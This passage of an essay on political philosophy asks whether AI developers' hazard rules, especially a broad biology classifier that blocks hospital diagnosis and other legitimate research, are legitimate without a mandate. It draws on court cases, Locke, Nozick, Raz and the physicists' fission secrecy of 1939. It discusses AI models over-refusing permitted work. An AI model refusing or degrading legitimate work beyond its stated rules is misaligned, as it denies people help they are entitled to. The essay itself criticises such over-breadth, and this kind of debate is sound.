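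Employers also defend their authority by saying that workers are free to leave. In the lectures *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government* (2015), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson replied that this was like denying that Mussolini was a dictator because Italians could emigrate. The comparison is harsh on a chatbot company, whose customers can leave in an afternoon, but it shows that a right to leave proves little unless we know how hard it is to leave.

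The speech defence relies mainly on the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws that limited how large social-media companies could remove or demote users' posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But it also held that a company expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts into a feed, so a state may not order it to carry views it wants to exclude if the state's only aim is to improve the balance of debate. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that AI output is protected speech too. If the speech is the developer's own, a law that made Claude answer questions would force Anthropic to speak.

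That protection covers only a company's own expressive activity, and some refusals express very little. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority in *Moody*, asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets the tool decide what that means. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, notes that she raised a similar doubt about companies that follow the directions of foreign executives, which could matter to DeepSeek or Alibaba. Refusing to help with a nerve agent plainly expresses the developer's view of nerve agents, but blocking a question about caterpillars expresses no view of caterpillars, and Anthropic itself regarded such blocks as errors. The speech defence is therefore strongest for narrow refusals, which the developer can already justify by its wish to avoid complicity.

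### How American courts separate companies from the state

Later courts have read *Marsh* narrowly. New York City had chosen a non-profit company to run Manhattan's public-access television channels, where residents can air their own programmes. The company suspended two producers after showing their film criticising it, and they sued. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the First Amendment did not bind the company. A private body becomes a *state actor*, with the state's constitutional duties, in only a few situations, such as when it performs a function that has traditionally belonged to the state alone, when the government compels its action, or when the two act jointly. A government licence, contract or monopoly is not enough.

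The American Constitution Society's essay *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* objected that free-speech law now protects people who own a forum much better than people who need to use somebody else's. The courts have not accepted this objection. In *Prager University v. Google LLC* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that YouTube is a private forum however widespread it is. Eric Goldman's *YouTube Isn’t a State Actor (DUH)* quotes the court's point that YouTube, unlike Chickasaw, does not perform "all the necessary municipal functions".

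By these standards an AI developer is a private company. Advising scientists has never been a job for the state alone, since universities, publishers and consultants have always done it and decided what to withhold. A refusal is more likely to count as governing when the government compels it. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign users, the state arguably made that decision. The researcher in Brazil still could not have used this argument, because the Supreme Court has said that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the US Constitution.

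The *Halleck* dissent may matter more in future. Justice Sotomayor wrote that the city had handed its duty to the company, which "stepped into the City's shoes" and took on the city's obligations. If a government appointed a developer to decide which laboratories may use a dangerous model, her reasoning would give those laboratories constitutional protection against the developer, whereas under the majority's reasoning the appointment alone would not.

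Treating AI developers as state actors would be a mistake. In *The New Governors*, a study of how Facebook, YouTube and Twitter moderate posts, Klonick (2018) warned that platforms bound by the state's duties could no longer remove obscene or violent material. A developer in that position might have to defend a refusal to discuss toxins as if it were government censorship. US constitutional law allows only two outcomes, and both are bad for hazard rules. A company is either a private actor that owes users nothing under the First Amendment, or a state actor that may lose the power to refuse things that nearly everyone wants it to refuse.

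### Government without a state

Klonick instead described the platforms as governors. They have a central body, established rules and procedures for applying them, and they revise the rules after outside pressure. A post on Balkinization (2018), a blog by constitutional lawyers, interpreted her account as describing a kind of authoritarian constitutionalism, in which the platforms follow complex rules of their own but face few legal limits.

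Anderson developed a broader definition for workplaces. As Raekstad quotes it, people live under *private government* when authorities can give them orders and punish disobedience in some part of their lives, and treat the orders and the reasons for them as none of their business. This fits an account ban better than a refusal, because Fable gives the gene-therapy researcher a weaker answer without ordering her to do anything.

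The philosopher Seth Lazar's account in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2025) fits more closely. He writes about *algorithmic intermediaries*, systems that stand between people and shape how they deal with one another. Whoever runs such a system can govern without commanding anyone, by changing what people can do through it. Scientists increasingly use language models to reach each other's published work, and a classifier controls part of what gets through.

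Claire Cutler, Virginia Haufler and Tony Porter argue in *Private Authority and International Affairs* (1999) that companies hold authority, as opposed to mere power, when the people under their rules accept those rules as legitimate. AI developers may not yet meet that condition. Clicking "accept" is weak evidence that users see the rules as legitimate, and biologists' open complaints that the blocks are excessive are evidence against it.

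### Five features of a governing rule

These accounts suggest that a rule is closer to government if it applies generally, if the people under it cannot easily leave, if its maker can punish them, if it serves a public aim, and if the state has left or handed the job to its maker. No single feature is enough. A chess club has general rules and can expel members, and a charity has a public aim, but neither governs. The table compares Anthropic's biology block in autumn 2026 with two cases that courts have decided.

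| Feature | Chickasaw | YouTube | Anthropic's biology block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General rules | A posted ban on soliciting without a permit | Published guidelines for all users | One classifier for all ordinary users, with exceptions for vetted ones |
| Hard to leave | Yes, residents would have to move house | Partly, since other sites may have a smaller audience | Hardly at all for students, but costly for some researchers |
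| Sanctions | Arrest by a deputy whom the company paid | Restriction or removal of videos | A weaker answer; a ban only for suspected breaches |
| Public aim | Mixed with the owner's interests | Mixed with the owner's interests | Mainly public |
| Function of the state | Streets, sewers and police | None | Protection from attack, which the state shares with many others |

How hard it is to leave varies most between users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million users a week, but that figure measures reach, and many of those people could switch to Gemini or Claude tomorrow. Whether a researcher is stuck depends on how many developers offer models that can and will answer her question well, which is a much smaller market than the one for chatbots.

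A programmer with an ordinary task has many alternative models. The gene-therapy researcher may have only one, GPT-Rosalind, and only if her employer qualifies. Losing access to Mythos 5.1 can matter a lot in molecular design, where it did much better than the usual methods. Her colleague in Shanghai cannot use Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. Open-weight models reduce these losses to the extent that they can do the same work.

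Developers' sanctions are mild compared with a state's, since no company can fine or imprison its users. A refusal is hardly a punishment, but a ban is. Anthropic's bans also restrict other people, because anyone who gives a banned person access breaks the policy too. A scientist banned by mistake therefore cannot borrow a colleague's account within the rules.

Hazard rules differ from many others in the same document because they have a public aim. Anthropic's ban on training other models on Claude's answers mostly protects its business, and a company needs no mandate for that. With the biology block, the company weighs the whole world's safety against particular researchers' work. Voters normally expect some control over whoever makes that kind of decision.

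States have left much of this job to the companies without assigning it to them. Governments regulate pathogens, laboratories and weapons, but in the United States developers mostly decide which biology questions a model answers. The US government also had a consulting role in the plans for wider access to Mythos 5, so the division between public and private decisions is already unclear.

On this test, a developer that refuses a declared attacker governs nobody. The wide block governs in part, and it governs professional biologists much more than anyone else, because they face a general rule with a public purpose and some of them have no equally good alternative. The result is stranger for the researcher in Shanghai. She is more like someone stopped at a border than like a subject, because Anthropic denies her access and so never gives her orders or punishes her.

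### Exemptions for governments

Unlike individual users, governments can bargain over the rules. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions by contract to a government customer's public mission and legal powers. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (March 2026) gives the example of foreign intelligence analysis by selected agencies. The bans on designing weapons, malicious cyber operations, disinformation, censorship and domestic surveillance stayed in force, and the exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, which have lighter safeguards than ASL-3. Under those terms, no government could have used the exceptions to get help with a pathogen from one of the strongest models.

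OpenAI reviews national-security and intelligence uses before it allows them. Meta's licence for its Llama models bans military use, but in November 2024 the company opened the models to US national-security agencies and their contractors.

These exemptions are compatible with the view that the rules are private, since any large supplier negotiates with its biggest customers. Treating agencies differently is also reasonable, because the law allows an intelligence service to do things that it forbids to private citizens. But one of Anthropic's criteria is the degree of "independent and democratic oversight" of the agency and its use of AI. Anthropic therefore judges how accountable a government is, though its own users have no such oversight of it. None of the published criteria concerns how urgently an agency needs the model, so they would give no priority to a health ministry during an outbreak.

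An individual can apply to a verification programme, but on conditions the company has already set. Balkinization (2025) describes online speech as a triangle in which both states and the owners of private infrastructure govern users. Legal doctrine tends to give the resulting speech rights to the companies. The exemptions follow the same pattern, because states and developers negotiate the terms without the gene-therapy researcher.

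### What a partial governor owes

In *Private Government*, Anderson contrasts private government with public government, in which every member has some say and some chance of redress. A developer that governs only some people, on some subjects, does not owe the whole world a vote. *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005), by Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart, suggests more modest duties. It counts private bodies with regulatory functions among the world's administrators, and says they should meet standards of transparency, participation, reasoned decisions and legality, and allow effective review.

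Reasons are the easiest of these to provide. The Florida and Texas laws in *Moody* also required platforms to explain each removal to the user. One appeals court thought that explaining millions of decisions a day would be too great a burden. Another thought that the platforms only had to expand their existing complaints process, and the Supreme Court left the question open. A developer's burden would be lighter, because Fable already notifies users when it passes them to another model, and the notice could include the category of rule that applied. Detailed reasons might teach attackers how to reword a request, so the explanation should name the category and leave out what triggered the block.

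To be consistent, the developer must publish the rule it actually applies. If its classifier covers most of virology, it should say so in its usage policy and notify users when the classifier changes, as it does when the policy changes. Vetted researchers with the same safeguards and purpose should get the same access unless the developer can point to a relevant difference in risk. If governments can get exemptions, the developer should publish which governments have them, or at least how many, and for what kinds of work.

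Review means that someone who did not make the original decision reconsiders it and can reverse it. This matters most for bans and rejected applications to trusted-access programmes, where a mistake can delay someone by months. A student whose caterpillar question went to a weaker model needs much less review.

The developer should also tell users when a government has ordered or requested a refusal. An appeal to Anthropic in June 2026 could not have restored the foreign researchers' access, because only the Commerce Department could withdraw its order.

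## Does preventing a catastrophe need a mandate?

A developer that blocks most biology research partly governs the biologists, and nobody authorized it to. The block could still be legitimate. Some philosophers think anyone who can prevent mass death may act without permission. Others think nobody may make rules for people who have no say in them, however good the rules are.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish two senses of legitimacy in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right. Only the normative sense matters here, so a survey showing that users trust OpenAI would not settle whether it has the right to rule.

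Normative legitimacy also gives people a reason to follow a rule whatever they think of its content. A virologist already has a good reason not to make a virus more contagious, because people might die. If Anthropic has the right to rule on such matters, she also has a reason to accept a block she thinks is silly.

### Three requests

The arguments are easier to test on particular cases:

1. An anonymous user asks how to change a respiratory virus so that it spreads more easily between people.
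2. A hospital laboratory in north-eastern Brazil asks for help with growing a bacterium from patients' blood. The bacterium causes melioidosis, a tropical disease that occurs in the region, and doctors need the result to choose the right antibiotic.
3. A security tester asks for help with breaking into a client's network. The client has agreed in writing.

Anthropic's written policy forbids the first request and allows the other two, but its biology classifier may well catch the second, because US regulators list this bacterium as a possible weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI both limit help with the third for users they have not approved.

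### The right to restrain and the duty to rescue

John Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), imagined people in a *state of nature*, with no common government over them. He thought that the law of nature, which forbids harming others, would be useless unless somebody could enforce it, and concluded that everybody may. A developer could adapt his argument:

1. Everyone has a right to preserve mankind, and so to restrain whatever endangers it.
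2. Where no common government does this, anyone may.
3. No common government decides what an AI model may tell people in Brazil, Nigeria and the United States.
4. So a developer may restrain dangerous users anywhere without a mandate.

Locke expected readers to find it "a very strange doctrine" that everyone has a natural right to punish. He asked them to explain how a state can punish a foreigner who never agreed to its laws, and answered that the state uses this same natural right. This helps the developer's case because, if Locke was right, the US Congress has no more of a mandate from a Brazilian hospital than Anthropic has.

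The argument applies to the first request and little else. Locke allowed people to restrain those who break the law of nature, but only as much as needed to prevent the violation. The Brazilian laboratory has not broken that law, and neither has the tester, because his client agreed to the intrusion.

The third premise is also only half true. Locke held that people who form a political society hand their private power of enforcement to the public. Americans have a common government that could regulate AI models, whether or not it has done so. A strict Lockean would therefore let Anthropic and OpenAI restrict foreigners more freely than Americans, which is hard to accept when foreigners already have fewer ways around a block.

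Locke also worried that people judge badly in their own cases, and he thought absolute monarchy made this worse. In a passage reprinted in SparkNotes' *Of the State of Nature*, he asks how such a government improves on the state of nature, when one man commanding a multitude "has the liberty to be judge in his own case". A company with hundreds of millions of users is more like that monarch than like a villager who chases off a poisoner. Its staff both write the rule and decide whether a block was a mistake.

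Duties of rescue offer the developer another argument:

1. Anyone who can prevent a terrible harm at small cost must do so.
2. A developer can prevent some attacks at small cost by refusing to help.
3. Nobody needs permission to do what they must do.
4. So a developer needs no mandate to refuse.

The second premise is true of the first request, where refusing denies an attacker something he had no claim to, but refusing the second request mainly harms the laboratory and its patients. A rescuer may take a stranger's boat to reach a drowning man, but most people think he should pay if he damages it. In 1910 the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled that a shipowner had acted reasonably in keeping his vessel tied to someone else's dock during a storm, but still owed the dock's owner for the damage.

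The patients with melioidosis need rescuing too, though that doesn't automatically give them a claim to Anthropic's help. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution has a duty merely because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. But a developer that justifies its rule as a rescue has to count the people the rule leaves in danger.

### Paying people for a restriction

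Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), considered a man with epilepsy who wants to drive. He might drive all his life without hurting anyone, and nobody can tell in advance. Nozick thought that others may keep him off the road on one condition:

1. People may forbid an activity that only might harm them, if it is especially dangerous when a particular person does it.
2. If almost everyone does the activity, the ban can put that person at a disadvantage compared with the normal situation.
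3. Those who gain security must then compensate him for the disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis.
4. A ban without compensation wrongs him.

Nozick argued that people may have a right to forbid something only if they compensate those they restrict. He was replying to the objection that people either have the right to forbid it, and owe nothing, or have no such right and should stop.

He excluded some cases from compensation. People owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, and the first request falls into the same category. A factory owner who must give up a dangerous process is also owed nothing if he has other ways to earn a living. A tester with plenty of other work is in a similar position.

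The laboratory is more like the driver, because hospitals everywhere grow bacteria from blood. Nozick counted the driver's loss because the driver lives in a society that depends on cars, even though he is no worse off than in 1880. Likewise, even if the laboratory is no worse off than in 2020, when no such model existed, its claim becomes stronger as other hospitals come to rely on models that it cannot use.

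Under Nozick's principle, a ban should not exist if the people it protects gain less than the restricted people lose, because those protected will not be willing to pay enough compensation. The earlier invented examples, in which a rule saved either 500,000 or 100 expected lives, show how this test might work. Spread over 8 billion people, saving 500,000 lives cuts each person's chance of dying by one in 16,000, and saving 100 cuts it by one in 80 million. If everyone paid one cent, that would raise $80 million, or $800 for each of the 100,000 harmless conversations that the imaginary classifier blocked. A person paying a cent would be valuing their own life at $160 in the first case and $800,000 in the second. Anyone would gain by paying in the first case, but the second is probably too expensive for many people in poor countries.

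Nobody can collect that cent, but a developer can charge its own customers. Anthropic's customers got Fable 5 sooner because of the broad block, so it makes sense for them to pay for a hospital's access or paperwork. A developer that believes the higher estimate of the danger has little excuse for leaving the hospital to pay.

Compensating people for risk does not settle who decides which risks are too great. Nozick noticed that many small risks, each too slight to frighten anyone, can add up to one that frightens everybody, so somebody must choose which to allow. Most people accept trains but reject compulsory Russian roulette with the same odds of death, because they think trains are worth the risk. Nozick recognized that a state of nature has no central body entitled to make such choices.

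Biology questions create a similar problem, since almost all of them are harmless but together they carry some risk. Charles Fried, whom Nozick discusses, suggested that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks because everyone gains the same freedom. Under such an agreement, people could presumably still ask ordinary microbiology questions, but someone would have to decide which questions are ordinary.

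Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's larger attempt to justify the minimal state from natural rights fails at every step. The claim that people should pay for a restriction that protects them is plausible without that justification, and it resembles what the Minnesota court said about the dock.

### Authority that serves people's own reasons

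The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that authority can be legitimate without coming from its subjects. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), revisits what he called the *service conception*. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out its main conditions, which lead to this argument:

1. An authority helps a person if she acts better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by not following them.
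2. The matter must be one in which acting rightly is more important than deciding for oneself.
3. The authority must base its directives on its own weighing of the reasons that apply to her.
4. An authority that meets these conditions has the right to direct her, and in general her consent is not needed.

Raz's conditions apply to the commands in the usage policy and to the developer's expectation that users will accept a block rather than try to get around it. They do not apply to a refusal alone, because a refusal does not direct anyone to do anything.

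A developer might meet these conditions for the first request. A curious biologist has a strong reason not to start an epidemic, and a company that has paid experts to study the danger may judge a particular question better than she does. The second request is different because the microbiologist knows her own work much better than Anthropic's staff do. The company weighed biologists' interests in general when it set up the classifier, but nobody weighed this patient's need for an antibiotic. The tester's case is similar because the most important fact is the client's permission, which the classifier cannot check.

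The developer can answer that the microbiologist also has a reason to support a scheme that stops disguised attackers, just as a driver has a reason to stop at a red light on an empty road. This is a fair reply while no better scheme exists, but it is much weaker when the developer can vet the hospital and give it access.

Kirby points out that Raz may have intended a further condition. He quotes Raz's statement that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects", though other parts of Raz's work imply the opposite. If the condition holds, a company whose classifier blocks questions that its written policy allows would struggle to meet it, because the hospital cannot tell from the policy whether the rule serves the hospital's reasons.

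Some of Raz's critics think that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, such as consent or membership of a community. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* goes further and argues that Raz's first condition does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. The critics have a point. Swedish traffic engineers may know better than Brazilian ones how to prevent road deaths, and Brazilian drivers might live longer under Swedish speed limits, but Sweden still has no right to set speed limits in Brazil. Similarly, a developer's better judgement gives a hospital abroad a reason to listen, but does not by itself make the developer's rule binding on the hospital.

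### Who is owed a say

The philosopher Robert Goodin, Lepora's co-author on complicity, has also written about who should take part in a democratic decision. In 2007 he examined the principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say, and found that it leads a long way:

1. Everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.
2. Nobody knows in advance whom a decision will affect, so everyone it might affect should have a say.
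3. A hazard rule might affect anyone alive, because an epidemic could reach anyone.
4. So everyone alive should have a say in hazard rules.

Goodin accepted that, taken strictly, the principle would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. This makes it more useful as an ideal than as a test that any institution could pass. It also counts against permissive developers as much as strict ones. If Anthropic needs the world's permission to refuse a question about a virus, a developer that answers it needs permission too, since the people who might die in a resulting epidemic never agreed to the risk. The lack of a mandate therefore doesn't show that a model should answer.

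Another difficulty is that people's stakes are unequal. In the two invented examples, the average person's stake was a one in 16,000 or one in 80 million chance of dying over a decade. A patient with undiagnosed melioidosis has far more to lose from a block. If all 8 billion people voted, the majority could easily outvote the few who need the answer.

Thomas Christiano bases democracy on equality:

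1. Society should publicly treat its members' interests as equally important.
2. People are biased towards their own interests and understand other people's badly.
3. So people with roughly equal stakes in common rules should have an equal say in making them.
4. A rule-maker who denies them that say treats them as inferiors.

The second premise fits hazard rules well, because even conscientious staff in California are likely to see an obscure tropical bacterium as a possible weapon before they see it as an illness. But stakes in hazard rules are very unequal, and Lefkowitz (2016) points out in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that Christiano must regard a law as illegitimate if people with unequal stakes had equal votes on it. Christiano's alternative to a world democracy is a fair association of democratic states. Lefkowitz thinks its real advantage is that each state may decide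 whether to enter an agreement. This would give Brazil's government a say in the decision, but it would not give the hospital a direct one.

Arash Abizadeh starts from coercion. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, challenged the view that a state may settle its entry policy alone, and his argument suggests one about developers:

1. Whoever exercises coercive power owes a democratic justification to everyone subject to it.
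2. A state's border controls subject foreigners as well as citizens to coercion.
3. So foreigners should be able to take part in the political process that makes the border laws.
4. A developer's hazard rules also subject people abroad to coercion.
5. So those people should be able to take part in making hazard rules.

The fourth premise, which is not Abizadeh's, is the weak one. The political philosopher David Miller argued that even immigration controls are not coercive, because a closed border prevents people from doing one thing but leaves them free to choose among others. Abizadeh replied to Miller in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010), and his argument is plausible for borders, since guards can use force. But a developer that declines to answer threatens no one and leaves the laboratory as free as it was before.

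Withholding help comes closer to coercion in a few situations. A developer that threatens to close a hospital's account pressures it to avoid legitimate questions. If the hospital has rebuilt its work around the model, losing the account leaves it worse off than if it had never had one. A government order to cut off foreigners is different because the state is using its power to command the company. In the ordinary case, the Brazilian laboratory still has a complaint, but it should be that the rule is unfair or that whoever made it had no right to.

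*Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, a critique of Abizadeh, would also limit the first premise. It argues that state coercion needs democratic legitimation only for those subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. If that is right, a short restriction that people can easily avoid needs much less authorisation than a lasting one they cannot avoid.

### A standard without a world vote

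Buchanan and Keohane look for a standard between these positions. They argue that the consent of states is not enough, because some states are tyrannies. Even democratic consent may mean little if a weak country has no reasonable alternative to joining, as with the World Trade Organization. They also do not require global democracy, because the world has no electorate or political community that could exercise it. Their standard has six main parts, which the table applies to hazard rules.

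| Condition | What it requires | Developers in autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent of democratic states | Ongoing consent from democracies that respect rights | Weak: US officials helped to plan some releases, but no association of democracies approved the rules |
| Minimal moral acceptability | No persistent violation of the least disputed human rights, such as physical security | Met: declining to answer violates none of them |
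| Comparative benefit | No feasible alternative that would do much more good | Met for narrow refusals; doubtful for wide ones where vetting is possible |
| Integrity | No gross gap between conduct and stated rules or goals | Mixed |
| Accountability | Standards, information for those who apply them, and the power to impose a cost for failure | Weak for most users |
| Transparency | Information that outsiders can obtain and use, and public reasons for disputed policies | Partial |

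Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, whose design requires the consent of states, so their standard fits a company imperfectly. But Keohane later adapted it to places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics, and worldwide AI services are in a similar position.

The integrity row is mixed because the companies' records are mixed. OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it dealt with the cyber risk, as a company that takes its own framework seriously would. Anthropic, however, left its biological filters off for some contractors' chats for eleven months. Integrity is also a flawed criterion for companies, because one that promises little can hardly fall short of its promises. A developer that publishes no hazard rules at all therefore has to be judged on comparative benefit.

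Most developers are accountable to investors, large customers and their home governments. A hospital in north-eastern Brazil can cancel its subscription, but OpenAI or Anthropic would lose almost nothing. Buchanan and Keohane describe the same problem at the World Bank, which has been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. They also want outsiders to be able to challenge the terms of accountability, including whom an institution must answer to.

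In their account, transparency gives outsiders the information they need to judge an institution, and its absence is itself evidence. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution does more good than harm, but they can tell whether it releases the information they would need to find out. Persistent secrecy counts against it, just as it counts against a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car. Developers have a better reason for secrecy than the car seller, because a detailed account of what a classifier misses would help attackers. But that reason does not justify withholding how many users they block in each country.

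Buchanan and Keohane hold that an institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of the substantive conditions it meets and the better it meets them. An institution that fails one can still be legitimate if there is no acceptable alternative, the situation without it would be bad enough, and it is able and willing to correct the fault. A ban on helping people make pathogens spread more easily does well by this standard. Blocking diagnostic work does worse. Its best defence is that the company has no better tool yet, and that defence weakens as the classifier or the vetting improves.

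### What makes a mandate more necessary

The positions disagree about where authority comes from, but they mostly agree about which rules are hardest to defend without authority. We can see this by starting with a rule that blocks only requests to make a pathogen spread more easily, and changing one thing about it at a time.

If the developer widens the rule to cover growing any dangerous microbe, the rule also restricts the Brazilian laboratory. Locke's right to restrain offenders doesn't justify that restriction, and under Nozick's principle somebody owes the laboratory compensation. The rule's breadth matters because each extension restricts more honest people whose own conduct gives no reason to restrict them.

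If the rule keeps its narrow wording but staff decide privately what counts as dangerous and who deserves an exception, it may block the same people as before, but nobody can tell whether it does. This discretion makes Locke's worry about people judging their own cases more serious, and Buchanan and Keohane think it weakens popular control even inside democracies.

The longer a restriction lasts, the stronger the case for a mandate, even if the rule's wording stays the same. A laboratory can wait two weeks for a better classifier, but after two years it has reorganised its work around the restriction, and the developer has had plenty of time to seek permission.

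The last feature is the *lack of substitutes*. A laboratory refused by one model loses only an afternoon if an equally good model will answer. But if every strong model blocks the subject, the laboratory's agreement to the terms is about as voluntary as a poor country's membership of the World Trade Organization. A broad rule is particularly bad when there are no substitutes, and matters much less when only one of ten similar companies adopts it.

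| | Making a pathogen spread more easily | Growing a pathogen for diagnosis | Testing a network with permission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breadth | Catches very few honest users | Catches routine hospital work | Catches a profession's daily work |
| Discretion | Small, since almost anyone would class the request the same way | Large: the company sets the classifier and picks the exceptions | Large: the company decides whose permission to believe |
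| Duration | Open-ended, but so is the reason | No end date, though Anthropic has narrowed the block | No end date, though Anthropic has loosened the block |
| Substitutes | An attacker has no claim to one | Textbooks, reference laboratories, weaker models | Ordinary tools, colleagues, vetted access |
| Need for a mandate | None for the refusal | Considerable once the company can vet hospitals | Moderate, and smaller where vetting is quick |

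The first column is too simple for the few licensed laboratories that study how pathogens become more transmissible. They can reasonably ask for an exception, and the regulator that licensed the work is a better judge of it than the developer. In the third column, the client has the authority to decide and has already agreed. As Nozick put it, "Voluntary consent opens the border for crossings". The developer only checks that the client exists and really agreed.

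### The emergency argument

Developers can concede all this and still say that there is no time. Their argument would be:

1. A grave danger is near, and the harm could not be undone.
2. No body with a mandate can act soon enough.
3. The restriction is no broader than the danger requires, given the tools available.
4. So a developer may impose it until a body with a mandate can take over.

This was a good argument when Fable 5 came out, because Anthropic had no precise classifier yet and no parliament was going to write a classifier policy within a month. Holding the model back would have made everyone wait, including the biologists.

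The conclusion includes a time limit, as governments' emergency powers usually do. Roman dictators served for at most six months until Sulla took the office without a limit. South Africa's constitution ends a state of emergency after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. One reason for a limit is that the excuse for acting without authorisation is a lack of time, and a legislature eventually has time to decide. Another is that the person with the power is a poor judge of whether the emergency is over. Requiring somebody else to renew the power addresses both concerns and makes the holder explain why the measure is still necessary.

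Anthropic deserves credit for narrowing its biology block in August and again in November 2026, but it chose both dates itself and set no date for the rest of the block to lapse. The second premise also weakens with time. Anthropic first turned on its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025, and eighteen months is long enough for a legislature to hold hearings, though not always to pass a law.

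If a developer acts because it cannot rule out a danger, the emergency has no natural end. The developer would need to say in advance what result, or what improvement in vetting, would lead it to lift the restriction.

An expiry date on a safeguard is dangerous if all the biological filters switch off when a committee fails to meet. Instead, the wide block could lapse into the narrow one, which would still stop requests like the first but allow hospital diagnosis. A developer that wanted to keep the wide block would then have to persuade somebody outside the company. If legislators refuse to take an interest, the developer can fairly say that there is nobody with a mandate to take over the decision, but it can still publish its reasons for the block and let it lapse when they no longer hold.

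### Who may authorise a rule for people abroad

If OpenAI gave the Brazilian laboratory free access to GPT-Rosalind and filled in the forms itself, most of the rule's burden on the laboratory would disappear, and the patients would get their diagnoses. But a company in San Francisco would still have decided what Brazilian doctors may ask about a disease in Brazil, and it could decide differently next month. Compensation of this kind answers the complaint that the rule is burdensome, but not the complaint that nobody in Brazil authorised it.

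The laboratory might authorise the rule itself by accepting the terms, but only if it has a real choice of models.

A US law that required AI developers to block questions about hazardous knowledge would give the restriction a mandate from American voters, but not from people in Brazil or other countries where it also applies. Buchanan and Keohane regard this as a general weakness of democracies, whose governments answer to their own people and tend to disregard the legitimate interests of foreigners.

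Brazil's government is the obvious candidate, because it is answerable to the patients and already decides which laboratories may handle dangerous microbes. It does not need a veto over everything a developer does. A developer may refuse to help make a virus more contagious even if a health minister asks, because the refusal concerns the developer's own part in a possible disaster. Brazil has a much stronger claim to decide whether a named hospital may grow a local bacterium to treat its patients. If Brazil's regulator vouches for the hospital, the developer should answer the hospital's questions unless it has specific evidence against that hospital. Setting the model's general limits would still take an agreement among several democracies, of the sort that Christiano has in mind.

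The researcher in Shanghai is harder to represent. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an illegitimate state's consent cannot make an institution legitimate, because "there is no legitimacy to transfer". If they are right about such states and China is one, giving its government a say in the rules would not give the researcher one. Buchanan and Keohane would rely instead on scientists, journalists and campaigners outside the institution, who can obtain information about a rule and press for changes on behalf of people whom no democracy represents. Some of these outsiders might argue her case well, but she did not choose them either.

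## What do scientists' own limits on dangerous research show?

Scientists have several times decided among themselves that some work was too dangerous to publish or carry out, before any government told them to. Their record is the best evidence of how well experts limit dangerous knowledge without a mandate, and of how long public authorities take to step in. Most of these scientists restricted only their own work. Companies that make DNA to order also restrict what others can do. They refuse some customers worldwide under a standard they wrote themselves, so they are the closest precedent for AI developers.

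### Physicists and the chain reaction

In January 1939 news reached New York that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, feared that each split might release enough neutrons to split more atoms, making an enormous bomb possible. He asked his colleagues to keep such work secret. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's history based on the participants' papers and interviews, reports that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" But in March, days after German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Fermi agreed to abide by the majority and delay publication.

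On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the scheme to Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would hold them back. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, and so did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr doubted that a bomb would work but went along with the plan, which he described as cooperation among laboratories "outside the dictatorship countries". The plan was a pledge among its members, but it would also have cut off German and Soviet physicists, who had no say in it.

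Joliot refused within a week. Weart found several reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. His team doubted that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also thought private copies would leak to Germany anyway, and a mistaken press release had convinced them that the Americans had already published. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, had blamed only one published letter.

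Most of the other important laboratories had agreed to withhold such results, but the agreement failed because the French refused to join. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, alerted their governments, and official research began.

The second attempt worked better. In April 1940 Szilard asked a US government committee to do something about secrecy, and an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves as they saw fit. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors in June. Within weeks his committee was reading American papers on fission before publication and withholding the sensitive ones, with no government involvement. Breit promised that the withheld papers would eventually be published with their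 original dates. Szilard had proposed paying young physicists for the papers they gave up, an early version of Nozick's compensation.

Fermi's measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor was among the withheld results. German scientists got the measurement wrong and gave up on carbon, and Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is the strongest case for experts acting without a mandate. But these scientists succeeded in one country, in a field small enough to coordinate by mail, when nearly all of them feared the same enemy.

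### The pause in genetic engineering

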